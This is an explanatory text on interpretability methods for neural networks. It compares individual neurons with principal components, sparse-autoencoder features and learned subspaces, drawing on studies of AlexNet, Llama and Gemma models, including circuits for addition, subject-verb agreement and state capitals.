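All the counts so far use individual neurons as the units of a layer's activity, but researchers can describe the same activity along other directions. A feature spread over several neurons may need only one direction in a rotated basis. If language models contain many such features, a few well-chosen directions might replace a list of 3,200 arithmetic neurons.

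An explanation that uses few directions can also be uninformative. Apart from the final rescaling, the logit for 158 minus the logit for 157 equals the dot product of the last residual-stream vector with $e_{158} - e_{157}$. One direction therefore determines that choice in any model, and finding it doesn't show how the model subtracts. A new basis improves on neurons only if a few of its directions work on examples that researchers didn't use to choose them, and if someone can work out what those directions represent.

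Most comparisons with neurons involve one of three alternatives:

| Unit | How researchers obtain it | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | Find the directions along which activations vary most | A few directions cover most of the activity | A direction with high variance may mix concepts or have little effect on the task |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Train a second network to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary | There can be more features than dimensions, which superposition calls for | The rewriting is inexact and takes extra training |
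| Learned subspace | Train a set of directions until swapping them between prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts | It can capture a quantity spread over many neurons | It requires a hypothesis in advance and may fit a quantity the model doesn't use |

### Principal components in an image classifier

The first principal component of a layer's activations is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. A layer has at most as many principal components as neurons.

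*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the network's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the top 42 principal components accounted for 80 percent of the variance in the activations. It took the 2,782 neurons that varied most to account for the same share.

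Principal components must do at least as well as neurons in this comparison, because no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can cover more variance. The size of their advantage depends on how much the neurons vary together. If two neurons vary equally and independently, one principal component covers half of the variance, the same as one neuron. If the two always rise and fall together, one component covers all of it. The gap between 42 components and 2,782 neurons therefore shows that AlexNet's neurons vary together a great deal.

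The network may not use all the variance that Dey and colleagues measured, because they sampled activations before the nonlinearity, which in AlexNet replaces negative values with zero. A neuron whose input varies between −10 and −2 has a large variance but always sends zero to the next layer.

Dey and colleagues' second measure tests more directly whether the network uses a direction. They ablated directions one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and tracked AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they ablated principal components than when they ablated neurons. This is good evidence that the top components matter to the network, but weaker evidence against neurons, because one top component carries far more of the layer's activity than one neuron, and because they ranked neurons by variance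 instead of effect. Du and colleagues ranked neurons by effect when they found the 320 that Llama-3-8B needs for addition. Ranking AlexNet's neurons the same way might have narrowed the gap.

Dey and colleagues call both of these measures "completeness", meaning how fully an explanation reflects what a layer does, so higher is better. The completeness score for circuits is a different measure and is best at 0. The two ablation tests have a similar logic, but Dey and colleagues didn't propose a circuit for a particular task.

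They also tested whether people could interpret the directions. For each direction, they ordered image patches from one end to the other, showed 22 participants this sequence beside a shuffled copy, and asked which one had a coherent transition. On average, participants did better with principal components in every layer, and the difference was largest in one early layer and the first two fully connected layers.

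However, the participants didn't have to say what was changing. A sequence that ran from dogs on grass to cars on roads would look orderly even though it mixed animals, vehicles and backgrounds. Principal components also have to be at right angles to each other, so they can't give separate directions to features in superposition. The study makes a good case that AlexNet's activity is distributed, but not that each principal component stands for one concept.

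### Looking for the carry in addition

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares several units of explanation on the same language-model tasks. One task is two-digit addition. Researchers hypothesize that the model stores a "carry" variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more, and then look for units in the model that hold it.

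Researchers test whether a candidate set of units holds the carry by copying the units' activity from one sum to another. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. If the units hold the carry and nothing else, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of test pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

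For learned subspaces, Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2024), which starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them until these swaps succeed as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of swap to find the directions that led them to 28 addition neurons. For the other units, the directions are fixed in advance, and training only selects which to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

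| Units swapped | Gemma-2-2B: average over layers | Gemma-2-2B: best layer | Llama-3.1-8B: average over layers | Llama-3.1-8B: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace | 31% | 35% | 54% | 65% |
| Individual coordinates | 33% | 43% | 47% | 58% |
| Principal components | 32% | 44% | 37% | 56% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 32% | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| Whole vector | 29% | 35% | 35% | 45% |

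In Llama, the learned subspace did best, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the model's own coordinates. The pattern was similar on most of the benchmark's other tasks. For example, one task tests whether units hold the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In Llama's best layer, learned subspaces scored 91 percent on this task, individual coordinates 73 percent and sparse-autoencoder features 65 percent.

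Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse-autoencoder features are no better than "neurons", by which they mean coordinates of the residual stream. This is a disappointing result for sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to improve on these coordinates, but it doesn't show how MLP neurons would have done. Their score also doesn't account for how many units they swapped, so a high score doesn't mean that a few units were enough.

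All the scores for the carry are low. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as only faint signs of success. They suggest the results may differ because Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, while Gemma splits them into digits. They also consider that neither model may have a carry variable. That would fit the evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers by representing them as angles on circles, since adding angles doesn't require a carry.

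If so, the hypothesis being tested matters more than the unit of explanation. When Feucht and colleagues looked for the sum instead of the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, swapping 16 dimensions after one MLP block gave the expected answer for 96.6 percent of test pairs. The two tests used different prompts and procedures, but their results, 65 and 96.6 percent, differ much more than those of most units in the table.

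### When a search can find anything

Learned subspaces have an advantage over the other units because researchers fit them to the hypothesis. This is useful if the hypothesis is right, but a flexible enough search may also find a subspace that fits a wrong hypothesis.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark. One team extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions, which let the method combine activations in more complicated ways during training. On questions about cities, the simpler of the team's two methods raised Llama's best-layer score from 64 to 79 percent for a city's country and from 70 to 79 percent for its language. For the carry, its best score stayed at 65 percent, another hint that the activations may not contain the carry.

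Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods can find potentially any feature, including ones that are not in the model, and compare this to the problem with probes. A swap that changes the answer is better evidence than an accurate probe, but the method that chose what to swap may be partly responsible for the change. One way to check would be to run the same search for a quantity the model doesn't need to compute. If that search also scored well, the original result would be weak evidence that the feature is in the model.

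Neurons are less exposed to this problem because training fixed them before anyone had a hypothesis, so researchers can't adjust a neuron to fit one. Researchers still choose which neurons to study, though, and with 14,336 in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they could easily find some that fit by chance.

### Two changes that shortened the list of neurons

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far more parts. Arora and colleagues traced much of the difference to two choices in earlier work.

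The "neurons" in a circuit can be either the activations inside an MLP block or the coordinates of the block's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single activation can change all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit built from output coordinates may need thousands of them to represent that activation's contribution. Switching from output coordinates to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features.

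The other choice was how to estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two activations. Its estimates are noisy in deep models, and each one took ten backward passes in this study.

Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which needs only one. It first runs the model normally and then holds some quantities at the values they took: the attention patterns, the divisors in the rescaling steps and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's gate. This leaves a much simpler copy of the model for that one input. The score of neuron $n$ is

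$$\text{RelP}_n = \big(h_n(x) - h_n(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial h_n}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is its partner with a subject of the opposite number, and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the performance measure in the simplified copy.

The copy isn't completely linear, because a gated neuron still multiplies two quantities. Suppose these are 3 and 4, so their product is 12. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, which counts the contribution twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to rank neurons, and tested the resulting circuits by ablating neurons in the original model.

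### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The main test used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness under mean ablation.

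On this task, circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features needed about as many parts as circuits made from neurons, even though the autoencoders had eight features for every dimension, or 32,768 per layer, more than twice the number of neurons. Neurons were also competitive in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, widening the autoencoder from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference.

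The same small set of neurons passes both tests, which is strong evidence that it explains the ability. But the task is simple, involving two forms of a verb and short sentences built from templates. The circuit also contains only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that bring information about the subject to the end of the sentence kept working throughout.

The list of neurons is also shorter than a full account of how they work together. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and included the connections between them, their best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

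Nor does the success of the set mean that each member has a clear label. Arora and colleagues looked at a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries. Some of its members are easy to interpret, such as neuron 4140 in layer 17, which has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder:

| Neuron | Positive activations | Negative activations |
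|---|---|---|
| 12056, layer 19 | Plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| 11158, layer 30 | The English word "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| 13476, layer 30 | The end of English phrases that join two names with "and" | Plural verbs and nouns in other languages |

Neuron 11158 had the highest score of any neuron at the last word before the verb. Its connection with grammatical number makes sense, since the word "it" is singular, but few people would guess from its pattern that the neuron helps choose between "have" and "has". A researcher who kept only neurons labeled "singular" or "plural" would probably miss it.

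The neurons' roles are clearer when the neurons are grouped by position in the sentence than when each is labeled individually. The important neurons at the subject and the word after it are mostly in the middle layers and represent whether the noun is plural. Those at the last word are mostly in the final layers and represent the form of the upcoming verb.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They summed the logits of the model's five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 percent of this total, except for 12 they excluded by hand, which left 257 neurons.

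They then chose 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and the new answers fit the roles they had proposed for the groups. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

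Lindsey and co-authors (2025) had earlier found the same six categories in a different model. They used cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate what MLP blocks compute using features that are rarely active. Finding the same categories with ordinary neurons is impressive because it required no additional network.

The group names make the circuit look tidier than it is. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because they were easy to describe. The scaling experiments show that five of the groups can change the answer, but not that the 23 neurons can produce it without the other 234.

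Like any small ablation effect, the result for the "state" group is ambiguous because other neurons may compensate for the change.

The best evidence for a single neuron comes from the "say a capital" group. This group includes neuron 8079 in layer 23, the state-to-capital neuron that could flip most answers by itself. Its automatic label refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which describes where the neuron is active but not its effect on the model's output. The neuron also works through negative activations, so a method limited to positive ones would have missed it.

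Arora and colleagues present their results as a reason to use neurons more often, but they acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What sparse autoencoders add and leave out

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model and computes the activations of its features:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

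The function $g$ sets most of the values in $f$ to zero. A second step rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature, scaled by that feature's activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features.

The rebuilt vector $\hat x$ never matches the original exactly, so $x = \hat x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features missed. In their comparison on subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of allowing a circuit to include this error as one of its parts. Counting it as a single part favors the autoencoder, because the error has no interpretation and can contain any amount of information. Neurons have no such error term, because the MLP block's output is exactly the sum of their contributions and a constant.

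The dictionary can also split one concept into several narrower features as it grows. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for American cities might fire on Houston and Chicago but not on Dallas, because Dallas has its own feature. The label "American cities" would then be wrong for Dallas, and the first premise would fail as it does for many labeled neurons.

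Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well individual units separate concepts. They compared sparse autoencoder features with coordinates of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B, not with MLP neurons. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38 percent in the original model and about 18 percent with an autoencoder of 16,000 features.

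They also introduced a score that compares a unit's full range of activations on $k$ concepts:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on concept $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if a unit that is either on or off is on for 90 percent of texts about one concept and 10 percent of texts about another, $D$ is about 0.73 for those two concepts. A unit can therefore score fairly high without fully separating the concepts.

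| Texts | Original coordinates | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The features were better separated on all five datasets. Part of the gain may come from how the score treats rare features. Fereidouni and colleagues gave a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belonged to a single concept, so a feature that fired on only one text would score 1 automatically. A larger dictionary is likely to have more such features. The original coordinates are active on nearly every input, so they can't score 1 in this way.

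They also tested whether better separation makes it easier to remove one concept without damaging the others. Their own method weakens an activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept:

$$\tilde x = (1 - \pi)\,x$$

If an activation of a certain strength is three times as common on sports news as on all other news topics combined, the probability $\pi$ is 0.75 and the method reduces the activation to a quarter of its value. With this method, sparse-autoencoder features gave more precise results than the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers instead set the selected units to zero, the simple ablation that most studies of neurons use, the features were better in only 19 of 40. The advantage of features therefore depended on using the strength of each activation.

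These results and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues seem to disagree about sparse autoencoders because they test different premises of the single-unit argument. The separation score measures whether a unit responds differently to different concepts, which concerns the first two premises. Swapping units to change a specific answer tests whether the model uses them, which concerns the third. A feature can have a cleaner label than a neuron without better accounting for what the model does.

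### Training models to have simpler neurons

Researchers can also train a model whose neurons are easier to understand, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron can read from and add to every coordinate of the residual stream. Leo Gao and co-authors (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has far fewer connections. The resulting circuits are smaller and less entangled.

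In a sparse model, each neuron has few connections, so a person could list all of its inputs and everything it affects. That isn't practical for neuron 12439 in Llama-3-8B, which is a dense model. But a circuit found in a sparse model explains only that model, since training could lead a dense model to perform the same task by a different method.

Some changes in ordinary models may also make neurons more useful for explaining them. Arora and colleagues speculate that gated neurons let a model hold more features while keeping few of them active at a time. They also point to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. If they are right, neurons could explain newer models better than they explain GPT-2, the source of much of the early evidence against neuron-level explanations.
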